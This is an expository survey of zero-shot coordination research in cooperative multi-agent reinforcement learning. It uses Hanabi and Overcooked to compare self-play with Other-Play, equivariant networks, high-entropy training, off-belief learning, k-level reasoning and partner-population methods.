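An agent that plays well with agents from other training runs may still play badly with people. Hu and colleagues paired a published self-play agent with 20 members of a board game club. The agent averaged 20.99 points with agents trained from other seeds, but its teams with people averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games.

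Carroll and colleagues had already found a similar problem in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and plate and deliver it for a shared reward. They trained agents by self-play in five kitchens and paired them with a model that imitated human players. The agents did far worse with this model than with copies of themselves. In one kitchen, agents used only the top pot and waited beside it while their partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they played as if everyone would move in one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

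In tests with 60 people, an agent trained with a human model did better than the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The advantage was smaller than when the agents were paired with the imitation model, possibly because real people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits.

### Measuring conventions in people and agents

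A low cross-play score does not show which convention failed or when. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) looks for conventions in individual Hanabi plays. It uses the convention gap, a measure that *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) introduced a month earlier.

Before each play, a program calculates the exact probability that the card will fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player can see. If a card could be any of eight unseen cards and three of those are playable, the probability of failure is 5/8, or 62.5%. If players fail on only 10% of such plays, the convention gap is 52.5 percentage points.

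Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap is zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player acts only on what the game has shown, and the partner's choices carry no information beyond their literal content. If the first two conditions hold, a nonzero gap shows that the partner's choices conveyed something more. That extra information need not come from a convention, because a partner who simply tends to point at playable cards also produces a gap. A zero gap does not rule out extra information, since an agent that plays only cards it knows to be safe has a gap of zero with any partner.

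The October study used 425 two-player games from the public website hanab.live, in which 155 people made 9,017 plays. It compared the human play with that of agents trained by off-belief learning, a method that works in levels. At level 1, agents learn to interpret past actions only literally, and at each higher level they may infer more from those actions.

| Players | Convention gap (percentage points) | Average score |
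|---|---|---|
| Level 1 agents | 1.6 | 21.1 |
| Level 5 agents | 21.7 | 24.2 |
| People | 26.2 | 18.5 |

People had the largest gap and the lowest score, so the gap does not measure skill.

About three quarters of the level 5 gap came from the convention of playing a card when the partner points it out by its colour. Based on the literal meaning of the hint, playing such a card at once should have failed 41% of the time, but it failed 0.8% of the time. People followed the same convention about equally well.

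People also used a convention that the agents almost never did, in which a player hints about one card to get the partner to play another. In 193 cases, a person played a card that no hint had pointed to, immediately after a colour hint about a different card. The literal probability of failure was 69.6%, but only 5.7% of these plays failed. This pattern matches the "finesse", a convention that players on the website publish and teach. People who have never played together can therefore share an elaborate convention, provided they learned it from the same source. The results also describe players from a community with taught conventions, not people in general.

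The gap was largest in the middle of the game for both people and level 5 agents. It did not shrink as a hint got older. For level 5 agents, the largest gaps, about 62 points, were on cards they knew only by colour and had held for at least one more turn before playing.

Fukushima and Puphal then restricted how the level 5 agents could play. When the agents could not play a card immediately after a colour hint, their average score fell from 24.1 to 22.1, and they often played the card a turn later instead. Forbidding them to play cards known only by colour lowered the score by 5.8 points. The drops from blocking eight other narrowly defined types of play one at a time added up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84, apparently because the agents can often use one convention in place of another. The agents had not trained under these restrictions, so retraining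 might recover some of the loss.

When level 5 played with level 1, it often treated colour hints as instructions to play, but level 1 had not learned to give them that meaning. Its failure rate on plays right after a colour hint rose from about 1% to 13.3%. The pair averaged 19.3 points, less than level 1 scores with a copy of itself. The SAD agents averaged only 2.52 in cross-play, so an agent that relies on a convention its partner does not share can do much worse than one with no conventions.

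People make similar mistakes with AI partners. Fukushima and colleagues analysed games in which people played with one of three agents. People took similar literal risks with each agent, at 38% to 41%, but they failed on 34.4% of their plays with an agent that did not choose hints by reasoning about intent, compared with 14.4% with the best of the other two.

### Unfamiliar situations and weak partners

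Unshared conventions are only one reason an agent can fail with a stranger. The partner may also play badly or lead the agent into situations it never encountered in training.

A partner's self-play score gives a first indication of its skill. A stricter test is to train another agent specifically for that partner. If S is the original agent's self-play score, X its score with the stranger and B the score of the specially trained agent, then

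$$S-X=(S-B)+(B-X).$$

The first term reflects the partner's limits, and the second is what the original agent loses by not suiting this partner. Carroll and colleagues ran this test with their imitation model as the partner. B was lower than S, so the model's lack of skill explained part of the drop. B was also well above X, so the rest of the drop came from the original agent not suiting the model.

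The second term still combines unfamiliar situations with incompatible conventions. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) separate the two with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other. Bob sees the bulb and guesses the animal. The bulb reveals the animal whichever button Alice presses, so the players need no convention. Agents from different training runs still failed when paired, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own partner lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with every partner.

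Gessler and colleagues then tested agents in the original Overcooked kitchens. They collected situations from games between separately trained agents and started further self-play from them. Each agent still trained only with its own partner. The gap between self-play and cross-play scores fell from 61 to 8 points in one kitchen and from 104 to 44 in another. Much of the original gap therefore came from unfamiliar situations. In the ring-shaped kitchen, where agents must agree on a direction, 71 points of the 118-point gap remained. All the agents started from the same pool of situations, which may also have encouraged similar habits, so the test does not fully separate the causes.

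Carroll and colleagues had considered this explanation and thought it unlikely, partly because a planning program that works out new moves from any situation also did much worse with the imitation model. But that program did worse because it planned for a partner that moves optimally, and the imitation model was much slower. Practice in more situations would not necessarily correct that kind of error.

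Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, studied a task in which two agents had to reach the same one of two goals and stay there. Agents trained by self-play with many different goal positions coped well with new positions but scored lower with new partners, most likely because their conventions were incompatible.

A more direct test is to put agents from several runs in the same familiar situation and compare their actions. Zhang and colleagues did this in Overcooked with a cook standing just below a pot, holding an onion and facing left. Some agents preferred to move left, while others turned up towards the pot. If the agents all do well with their own partners, this difference points to conventions. In an unfamiliar situation, an agent often does nothing useful. When people left plates on several counters, Gessler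 and colleagues saw agents stand still in a corner or repeatedly put down and pick up the same onion.

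## Using symmetries to avoid arbitrary conventions

A robot that always keeps left can fail with half of the partners it has not trained with, because nothing in the game distinguishes left from right. Several training methods try to stop agents from relying on such arbitrary conventions. They keep the team reward and change only which of the high-scoring policies the agents learn.

A symmetry of a game is a relabeling of its states, observations and actions after which actions have the same effects with the same probabilities, agents make the corresponding observations, and the rewards are equal. Swapping "left" and "right" for both robots is a symmetry of the aisle game because they earn 10 on either side. If the right side were slower and earned only 6, the swap would not be a symmetry.

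In Hanabi, the five colours play identical roles, so each of the 5! = 120 ways to rearrange them is a symmetry. Swapping ranks is not a symmetry, because players must build each stack from 1 to 5.

A symmetry φ also turns one policy into another. The relabeled policy φ(π) acts in the relabeled situation as π acts in the original one:

$$\phi(\pi)\big(\phi(a)\mid\phi(h)\big)=\pi(a\mid h).$$

Suppose two agents hint red to mean "discard your first card". If φ swaps red and blue, the relabeled agents hint blue to mean the same thing. Both pairs get the same self-play score, but an agent from one pair would misunderstand an agent from the other.

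### The Other-Play objective

Self-play maximizes J(π¹, π²), the expected return of two policies that train together. Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed, instead maximizes

$$J_{\text{OP}}(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\big],$$

where φ is equally likely to be any of the game's symmetries. Agent 1 must therefore do well with every relabeled version of agent 2.

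Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, give a small example:

| | Agent 2: first action | Agent 2: second action | Agent 2: third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: first action** | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| **Agent 1: second action** | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| **Agent 1: third action** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first two actions could be swerving left and swerving right, and the third slowing down. Self-play agents learn to both pick the same one of the first two actions and earn 2, but agents from different runs may pick different ones and earn −2. Swapping the first two actions is a symmetry. If both agents always pick the first action, then half the time relabeling changes agent 2's choice to the second action, so the Other-Play score is (2 − 2)/2 = 0. If both always pick the third, the score is 1, which is the best possible.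 For the same reason, Other-Play agents pick the 0.9 lever in the lever game.

Hu and colleagues prove that the Other-Play score equals the return when both agents play the average over all relabelings:

1. Relabeling both agents with the same symmetry φ₁ doesn't change their return, so J(π¹, φ(π²)) = J(φ₁(π¹), φ₁(φ(π²))).
2. This holds for every φ₁, so it also holds on average when φ₁ is random.
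3. Applying φ and then φ₁ amounts to applying a single symmetry, φ₂. If φ is uniformly random, so is φ₂, whatever φ₁ is.

It follows that

$$\mathbb E_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\big]=\mathbb E_{\phi_1,\phi_2}\big[J(\phi_1(\pi^1),\phi_2(\pi^2))\big].$$

On the right, each agent independently draws a relabeling before the episode and keeps it until the end. The same thing happens when two strangers have learned the same strategy but made its arbitrary choices differently. Hu and colleagues conclude that if one designer uses Other-Play, the partner's designer can do no better than to use it too. They assume that all Other-Play runs reach the same policy, apart from relabeling.

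### Training with random labels

Other-Play needs only a small change to ordinary self-play. Each episode works as follows:

1. The algorithm draws a separate random relabeling for each agent.
2. Each agent receives its observations under its own labels and chooses an action.
3. The simulator translates the actions back into the original labels and advances the game.
4. The learning algorithm updates the policy from the team reward as usual.

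In Hanabi, one player might see the red cards as blue while its partner sees them as green. The partner then can't tell which colour the first player meant by "red", so a code that gives red a special meaning no longer works, but a convention that treats all colours alike does. For example, one of Hu and colleagues' agents used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to the SAD agents, with and without the extra task of predicting which cards were playable. The table gives average Hanabi scores:

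| Training | Self-play | Self-play with Other-Play | Cross-play | Cross-play with Other-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 23.93 | 2.52 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 24.06 | 17.65 | 22.07 |

Cross-play scores improved greatly, with almost no drop in self-play scores. Without card prediction, agents with the simplest network design coordinated almost perfectly with one another. More complex designs led to more varied strategies and lower cross-play scores.

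### The test with people

Each of the 20 board game club members who played with the published self-play agent also played a game with the best Other-Play agent. Hu and colleagues alternated which agent came first and gave each deck to two different people, one playing with each agent.

The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 points with people, compared with 9.15 for the self-play agent. These averages include the points teams scored before losing all three lives, which happened in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three.

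Cross-play scores did little to predict this difference. The self-play agent did not play as well with people as it did with near-copies that differed only in their random seed. Its average of 20.99 with those near-copies was close to the 22.07 among the Other-Play agents, whose network designs also varied.

The Other-Play agent may have done better because people also tend to treat the colours alike. But the self-play agent came from an earlier project with a different training setup, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of Other-Play.

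### Why Other-Play runs can still disagree

Treutlein and colleagues formalized the idea of coordinating without shared labels as a problem they call label-free coordination. Several designers receive the same game, each with their own random labels. They all use one agreed learning algorithm, but each trains a full team separately and keeps one agent from it. The kept agents then play one episode together. The problem is to find the algorithm that maximizes their expected return.

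Other-Play does not always solve this problem, as Treutlein and colleagues show with a game of two levers and two rounds. In each round, the agents earn 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 otherwise. Before the second round, each learns which lever the other pulled. Swapping the two players also counts as a symmetry, so the agents can't use a rule such as "player 1 decides".

The agents can only guess in the first round, which earns 0 on average. If their levers differ, they must guess again. If the levers match, they can coordinate in the second round in two ways: both repeat their choice, or both switch. Either plan earns 1 in the half of games where the first round succeeds, so its expected return is

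$$0+\tfrac12\times 1+\tfrac12\times 0=\tfrac12.$$

Both plans are optimal under Other-Play. But if one agent repeats and the other switches, they always fail after a successful first round, and their expected return is −½. Swapping the names of the levers doesn't turn one plan into the other, because an agent that repeats its choice still repeats it under the new names. Other-Play therefore never pairs a repeating agent with a switching one during training.

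With ten levers, the tie disappears because agents that have matched on a lever can both repeat it but have no way to agree on which of the other nine to switch to.

Treutlein and colleagues repair Other-Play by adding a rule for breaking ties:

1. Each designer trains several policies with Other-Play.
2. The designer records games played by each policy and replaces the labels with numbers based on their order of appearance. Repeating a lever then looks the same whichever lever it was.
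3. A neural network with fixed random weights, the same for all designers, gives each recorded game a score.
4. The designer deploys the policy with the highest average score.

An ideal version of this method is provably optimal for label-free coordination. In experiments, designers who each chose from 32 policies came close to the best possible cross-play score.

Treutlein and colleagues nevertheless consider their solution unsatisfactory. Sharing the weights of a random network is an arbitrary arrangement that strangers can't make. Everyone might choose "repeat" out of a natural preference for simple policies, but other games have no sensible tie-break. In one game, one agent has an unrelated extra task in a later round. Other-Play uses this difference to decide which agent changes levers after a mismatch. This rule raises the score but would be hard for a stranger to guess.

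A stricter proposed version of the problem lets designers share general ideas for an algorithm but not labels, random seeds, parameters or code. It has no exact definition yet because the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

Such ties may also partly explain why Hu and colleagues' basic Other-Play agents scored more than 8 points lower in cross-play than in self-play. Another possible cause is that the agents had not fully learned to treat the colours alike.

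### Equivariant networks

A policy is equivariant if relabeling its input relabels its output in the same way. If an equivariant Hanabi agent would hint red, it hints blue when red and blue trade places. Other-Play encourages this behaviour but doesn't guarantee it. Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination*, build it into the network by averaging over a set G of relabelings:

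$$S(f)(x)=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}g^{-1}f(gx).$$

The algorithm applies every relabeling in G to the observation x, runs the network f on each version, undoes the relabeling on each output, and averages the results. If x arrives with different labels, f runs on the same versions in another order, so the average changes only by the corresponding relabeling. This works only if combining any two relabelings in G gives another one in G.

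Averaging over all 120 colour rearrangements would be slow, so Muglich and colleagues used smaller sets. Arranging the colours in a circle and rotating it gives five relabelings. Allowing reflections as well gives ten. The method also works on agents that have already finished training, as these cross-play scores show:

| Agents | Original | Averaged over ten relabelings |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 2.52 | 3.61 |
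| Independent Q-learning | 10.53 | 13.62 |
| Other-Play | 15.32 | 16.48 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.77 | 23.89 |

Averaging over relabelings leaves a fully equivariant network unchanged. It improved the Other-Play agents, so they had not learned to treat the colours exactly alike, even though they had trained on all 120 rearrangements. But the gain was only 1.16 points, and most of the gap to self-play remained. Ties between different strategies could explain some of the remaining gap, but so could colour-based habits, since averaging over ten relabelings doesn't remove all of them.

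Muglich and colleagues also trained new agents with the smaller sets of relabelings and then applied the averaging. These agents had mean scores of 15.45 with five relabelings and 16.08 with ten, only slightly higher than ordinary Other-Play.

Equivariance alone does not make an agent a good partner, since an agent that acts completely at random is also equivariant. If a network has learned a very different code for each colour, averaging them produces nearly random behaviour. This may be why the SAD agents gained so little.

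### Learning which policies are equivalent

Other-Play and equivariant networks both need a list of the game's symmetries, which may be hard to find in a complex task. They also miss strategies that are equally good but differ in more than their labels. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a broader definition of symmetry. An expected return symmetry is a relabeling of actions and observations that turns every optimal self-play policy into another optimal one, whether or not it preserves the rules of the game.

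For example, two agents might earn a reward of 1 immediately if both choose one action, or one step later if both choose the other. Swapping the actions is an expected return symmetry because both choices have the same total value, but it is not a symmetry of the game because it changes when the reward arrives.

The definition uses policies that explore, giving every action some probability and better actions a higher one. Otherwise, a relabeling could satisfy the definition but work badly in situations that an optimal policy never reaches.

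In Hanabi, each designer in the experiment found these symmetries separately:

1. The designer trained six self-play policies with different seeds.
2. For each of 64 randomly chosen swaps of two actions, a neural network learned to relabel the observations so that the six policies still scored well.
3. The designer kept the 11 relabelings that best preserved the scores and used them in Other-Play.

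Muglich and colleagues used IPPO to train five agents with each of three methods. The average cross-play score was 4.02 with ordinary self-play, 8.61 with Other-Play over all 120 colour rearrangements, and 21.64 with the 11 learned symmetries. Self-play scores stayed between 23.7 and 24.1, so the learned symmetries made the agents more compatible without making them much weaker.

The result was less encouraging in OvercookedV2, an updated version of the cooking game. Cross-play rose from 6.74 to 15.8, but self-play fell from 162.33 to 27.81. The gap between the two scores shrank by about 144 points, only 9 of which came from better cross-play. A small gap can therefore mean that agents do almost as badly with their own partners as with strangers.

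The broader class doesn't solve the game with two levers and two rounds, because no relabeling of actions and observations turns "repeat" into "switch". The learned symmetries also depend on the policies used to find them, and a small set of them may not represent all the conventions that strangers might use.

### High-entropy training

Forkel and colleagues reached high cross-play scores without any list of symmetries. They trained agents with ordinary IPPO but strengthened a standard term that rewards randomness. The entropy of a policy,

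$$H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\log\pi(a),$$

is zero when the agent always picks the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. At every step, training adds α times the gradient of the entropy to the update. A larger coefficient α keeps the agents more random.

The effect is easiest to follow in the aisle with a slower right-hand side. If the partner keeps left with probability q, keeping left earns 10q and keeping right earns 6(1 − q). With the entropy term, training stops where the log-odds of keeping left equal the difference in reward divided by α. When both robots follow the same rule, this means

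$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(16q-6)/\alpha}}.$$

With α = 1, training can settle near q = 0 or near q = 1, so two runs may end up on opposite sides. With α = 5, the only solution is q ≈ 0.79. Every run favours left because it is the better side when the partner is unpredictable. After training, the designer makes each robot always take its most probable action, so they all keep left and earn 10 together.

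Forkel and colleagues prove that every game of the standard cooperative type has a threshold for α above which training leads to the same equivariant joint policy from any starting point. The proof covers exact gradients and a policy stored as a table of probabilities. An earlier version also covered noisy updates, but the researchers withdrew that part after finding a mistake.

The bonus must depend only on randomness at the current step. If agents also seek situations that will allow more randomness later, a larger α can encourage arbitrary choices. For example, if matching on either of the first two actions in the three-action game led to an extra round with many equivalent options, the agents could gain entropy by settling on one of those two actions.

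In Hanabi, agents trained with neural networks behaved much as the theorem predicts:

| Players | Cross-play, α = 0.01 | Cross-play, higher α | Self-play, higher α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.45 | 24.45 | 24.48 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 24.28 | 24.48 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 24.10 | 24.34 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 21.27 | 23.32 |

The higher coefficient α was 0.08 for five players and 0.05 for other player counts. The previous best cross-play score for two players was 24.30. Each condition had only four or five training runs, but the gains over α = 0.01 are far too large to be due to chance. Agents with simple networks that use only the latest observation needed a much higher α to become compatible.

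Some tasks require more reliable partners than high-entropy training allows. In one of the paper's examples, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. A correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can send a signal with no fixed meaning, show Bob the animal for a penalty, or end the game for a reward of 1. If the penalty is 3, high-entropy training finds the best plan for partners who haven't trained together, which is to show the animal and earn 7. If the penalty is 8, showing the animal would still earn 2, but Bob acts too randomly during training for this to seem worthwhile, so Alice learns to end the game.

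A similar problem arose in Yokai, a newer test of coordination, where the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when α was so high that the agents could no longer learn effectively.

### Choosing together during an episode

When all the options are alike, agents without arbitrary preferences have no basis for choosing one. In the original aisle, where both sides are equally fast, Other-Play gives every policy a score of 5. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in a game where two agents must privately pick the same one of five cards. Without a shared signal, two strangers match one time in five.

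Their method, MATE, lets the agents settle on a card during the episode. At each step, an agent receives a map of where its partner's network attended at the previous step. Other-Play still gives the agents different labels, so the algorithm first translates the map into the receiver's labels. An extra training term moves each agent's attention towards objects that its partner will soon attend to. Limiting this term to relevant objects, such as cards, discourages the agents from using an empty patch of the screen as a private code.

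Benintendi and colleagues report that MATE scored highest in cross-play in the card game, in Level-Based Foraging and in one OvercookedV2 kitchen. MATE requires a partner that exposes its attention map, and people and most other agents don't do this.

### Partners that use the same principle

All these methods are designed for partners that use the same principle. Hu and colleagues ask which learning rule independent designers should agree on, so the designers must share at least that rule. Wolski and colleagues found agents that were compatible across different programs, but those agents had all trained with Other-Play.

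How much this matters depends on the game. In the three-action game, an Other-Play agent gets a reward of 1 with any partner, because the third action always gives 1, but in the lever game it gets nothing with an ordinary self-play agent.

Two methods that both respect symmetries can also produce incompatible policies. With a partner that pulls levers almost at random, pulling a lever worth 1 earns about 0.10 on average, and pulling the 0.9 lever earns about 0.09. High-entropy training above the threshold therefore favours the nine levers worth 1, while Other-Play always chooses the 0.9 lever. If an agent trained with one method is paired with an agent trained with the other, and each takes its preferred action, they never choose the same lever.

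## Training with cautious beliefs or varied partners

Other-Play and high-entropy training both discourage arbitrary habits, but neither prepares an agent for partners that trained in a different way. Two other approaches try to do this. Off-belief learning changes what an agent infers from its partner's past moves, so that it takes a hint literally. Partner-diversity methods instead train the agent with many kinds of partner, in the hope that a new partner will resemble one of them.

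### Taking past moves at face value

When a Hanabi player points out a red card, a partner from the same training run may have learned that this means "play it". *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) keeps such meanings from forming by having the agent interpret all past moves as if a fixed policy π₀, usually one that acts at random, had chosen them. The agent plans its next move as if everyone will follow the new policy, π₁, from then on.

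A random player is as likely to point out a useless card as a playable one, so the hint conveys only that the card is red. Giving hints is still worthwhile, because the partner will use that fact sensibly. Hu and colleagues call such a policy grounded, meaning it relies only on information that the rules guarantee.

If hᵢ is the agent's history, τ a full course of play that fits it, and τ′ the play after the next move, the value of action a is

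$$Q(a\mid h_i)=\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid h_i,\pi_0)\,\mathbb E\big[R(s,a)+V^{\pi_1}(\tau')\big],\qquad \pi_1(a\mid h_i)\propto e^{Q(a\mid h_i)/T}.$$

The probabilities P come from π₀ and the later value V from π₁. The temperature T sets how strongly the agent favours the better action.

For a given π₀ and T, there is exactly one such policy, so in theory every training run reaches the same one. This policy can be worked out backward from the end of the game. The value of a last move depends only on the beliefs that π₀ implies, which settles the policy there. The move before it depends on those beliefs and the last move, and so on back to the start. Self-play doesn't determine the policy this way, because what a hint means depends on the policy that training is still changing.

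The argument requires players to move in turn. If both robots in the aisle choose at once, there are no past moves to interpret, and off-belief learning is identical to self-play. Hu and colleagues fix this by ordering the choices but hiding the first from the second robot, which then assumes the first robot chose at random. If the right side is slower, the second robot expects 5 from keeping left and 3 from keeping right, so it keeps left, and the first robot plans accordingly. If the sides are equally good, both robots choose at random and earn 5 on average.

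In Hanabi, training works as follows:

1. Random players play many games, and a network learns to predict a player's hidden cards from what that player has observed.
2. At each turn of the main training, the algorithm draws a possible hand from this network.
3. It simulates the agent's action and the partner's reply as if the agent held those cards.
4. It uses the rewards and the value of the resulting position as the learning target, while the real game continues with the real cards.

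The method therefore needs a simulator that can start from an invented position.

### The Cat and Dog game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with the cat-and-dog guessing game from the previous section. As before, a correct guess earns 10, a wrong guess loses 10, and Alice can end the game for a reward of 1. She can signal with a light that has no agreed meaning, which doesn't affect the reward, or remove a barrier to show Bob the animal, which reduces the reward by 5. Bob can also decline to guess, for a reward of 0.5.

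An off-belief Bob assumes that Alice set the light at random, which gives these rewards:

| Alice's move | Bob's best reply | Team reward |
|---|---|---|
| Signals with the light | declines to guess | 0.5 |
| Ends the game | none | 1 |
| Removes the barrier | guesses correctly | 10 − 5 = 5 |

Alice therefore removes the barrier. In ten training runs, these agents earned 5 both with their own partners and with agents from other runs. Self-play agents learned a code for the light and earned 10 with their own partners, but with agents from other runs they earned 10 about half the time and lost 10 otherwise.

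The sure 5 is half of what a shared code would earn. If a share f of Bobs reads the light as Alice intends and the rest read it the opposite way, signaling earns

$$10f-10(1-f)=20f-10,$$

which exceeds 5 only if f is above 3/4. Caution is the better choice unless one code is already widespread.

An Alice trained with off-belief learning assumes that Bob will use what he sees, so she would still remove the barrier at a reward penalty of 8. High-entropy agents ended the game at that penalty.

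### Adding levels

Repeating the procedure with the first policy as the new π₀ gives a level 2 policy, and further repetitions give higher levels. A level 2 agent assumes that past moves came from a sensible grounded player. If its partner passes up an apparently useful action, the agent infers that the partner knows a reason not to take it. Hu and colleagues prove that each level scores at least as well when playing with copies of itself as the level below does with its own copies, apart from a loss that vanishes as T approaches zero.

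They tested the method in two-player Hanabi with three outside partners: Rank Bot, which came from an Other-Play run, Color Bot, and Clone Bot, which imitates people from a gaming website. The table gives average scores, along with two versions of k-level reasoning that Cui and colleagues tested with the same kinds of partner:

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | Rank Bot | Color Bot | Clone Bot |
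|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |
| K-level, trained together | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.90 | 17.21 | 15.86 |
| K-level with best response | 23.40 | 23.29 | 17.01 | 17.62 | 16.59 |

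Level 1 shows how well a team can play with almost no conventions. Both colour and rank were known for more than 60% of the cards it played. For another 28%, only the rank was known, but Hu and colleagues found on inspection that these cards were safe whatever their colour.

Higher levels reintroduce conventions in an orderly way, but these suit some partners better than others. From level 2 to level 4, the score with Color Bot rose by 3 points while the score with Rank Bot fell by 1.5. Other-Play's score of 22.81 with Rank Bot is weak evidence of how well it plays with unfamiliar partners, because Rank Bot came from one of Other-Play's own training runs.

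### K-level reasoning

K-level reasoning also builds a hierarchy on random play, but each level learns the best response to the level below, assuming that all of the partner's past and future moves come from that level. Off-belief learning makes this assumption only about past moves.

The difference matters most at level 1. In Cat and Dog, a level 1 Alice expects Bob to guess randomly even if he has seen the animal, so she ends the game for a reward of 1. In Hanabi, hints to a random partner are wasted, and these level 1 agents score only about 4 points with one another, while level 1 agents trained with off-belief learning score nearly 21.

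Cui and colleagues found that the training schedule had a large effect at higher levels. Training five levels at once, for 24 hours in total, gave a cross-play score of 22.14, compared with 17.17 when the levels were trained one after another for 24 hours each.

Agents trained in sequence had adapted too closely to the finished agent below them. At level 5, they scored an average of 22.77 with the level 4 agent from their own run but 17.04 with those from other runs, and the share of games in which they lost all three lives rose from 0.4% to about 20%. When all levels train together, the lower-level partner keeps changing, so the agent practises in more situations and no single private code stays useful for long. Agents trained this way lost all three lives in under 1% of games, both with partners from their own run and with those from other runs.

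Cui and colleagues then trained one more agent as a best response to all the levels, mainly the highest ones. This raised the cross-play score to 23.29 without using the game's symmetries or invented positions. The agent scored 16.59 with Clone Bot, which they describe as the best result to date, compared with 16.00 for level 4 of off-belief learning. Hu and colleagues had measured 16.76 for that level, so the two methods are about equal on this test.

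### Practising with a population

That last agent succeeded by meeting several kinds of partner, and fictitious co-play is based on the same idea. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) describes the method. The designer first trains 32 partners by self-play from different seeds and keeps three copies of each: untrained, about half as good as the finished version, and finished. A new agent then trains with partners drawn from these 96 fixed policies. The different seeds lead to different conventions, and the weaker copies give the agent practice with partners who are slow or make mistakes.

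In the aisle, such an agent would meet partners that keep left and others that keep right. If it could see which way the other robot was drifting, it could learn to choose the same side.

Different seeds may still produce similar partners, so other methods reward variety directly. Maximum entropy population-based training (MEP) raises the entropy of the population's average policy. If one robot always keeps left and another always keeps right, each policy has zero entropy, but their average has an entropy of ln 2, about 0.69. Another approach rewards partners for doing well with their own teammates and badly with the rest of the population. This can backfire if partners learn to sabotage anyone they recognize as a stranger, since sabotage gives the new agent no useful practice.

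*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) introduces GAMMA, which trains a generative model on recorded games and draws new training partners from it. In games with people whose play was not in the training data, GAMMA agents scored significantly higher than agents trained directly with populations of simulated players. Adding human games to the training data gave the best results. But the generated partners can lack skills missing from the recorded games. When one simulated population had never learned to cook with tomatoes, the partners generated from its games didn't cook with them either, and agents trained with those partners played poorly with people.

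### Relabeling the partners

Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, increase the variety of an existing set of partners by applying a random symmetry of the game in each episode. A partner that uses red hints in a special way then seems to use blue or green ones instead. Other-Play relabels a partner that is still learning, which stops a code from forming, whereas here the partners' codes are fixed and the agent must learn to recognize them.

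The two-round lever game, now with ten levers and no penalty for a mismatch, shows the effect. The agent trains with five partners, each of which always pulls its own lever. An ordinary agent earns an average of 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 with them, but 0.6 with partners covering all ten levers, because it cannot follow the five unfamiliar partners. An agent trained with relabeling averages 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 in both cases.

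In Hanabi, Hammond and colleagues trained agents with six SAD partners and tested those agents with other SAD partners. Relabeling raised the average score from 13.09 to 15.40, and from 15.69 to 17.72 with Other-Play partners, which the agents had not trained with. The relabeled agents gave fewer colour hints, since an unknown partner might misread them. This hurt their play with off-belief partners, who take colour hints literally and need colour information for about 65% of the cards they play.

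### Choosing among specialists

A larger population of training partners helps only if the agent can make use of it. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) argue that a single agent trained with every partner tends to learn a compromise that works moderately well with most of them. They instead train several specialists and choose between them during play.

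They first measure how compatible two training pairs, A and B, are:

$$s(A,B)=\frac{J(A_1,B_2)+J(B_1,A_2)}{J(A_1,A_2)+J(B_1,B_2)}.$$

Two pairs of left-keeping robots have a similarity of 1, while a left-keeping pair and a right-keeping pair have a similarity of 0. An algorithm groups similar partners and trains one specialist per group. For each group, a network learns to predict what a partner will do next, such as fetch an onion or deliver a dish, and another network learns to predict this for partners in general. During play, the agent switches to the specialist whose group's predictions are closest to the general ones.

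The test partners were ten new agents in seven Overcooked kitchens. The specialists matched or beat a single agent in six kitchens when agents could see everything, and in all seven when their view was limited. In the hardest kitchen, their advantage grew with the number of training partners. However, the new partners came from the same procedure as the training partners, with randomly altered rewards, and the study included no people.

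### Varying the kitchen or blocking parts of it

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) vary the task rather than the partner in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their agents train only by self-play, but each time in a new Overcooked kitchen from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ kitchens. A private routine such as "wait at the third counter" is useless in the next kitchen, so the agents should learn general habits, such as keeping out of each other's way.

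In simulated tests on five kitchens left out of their training, these agents scored higher in cross-play than agents trained in those kitchens by self-play or fictitious co-play. The fictitious co-play agents, which had each trained in only one kitchen, scored zero on 100 further kitchens.

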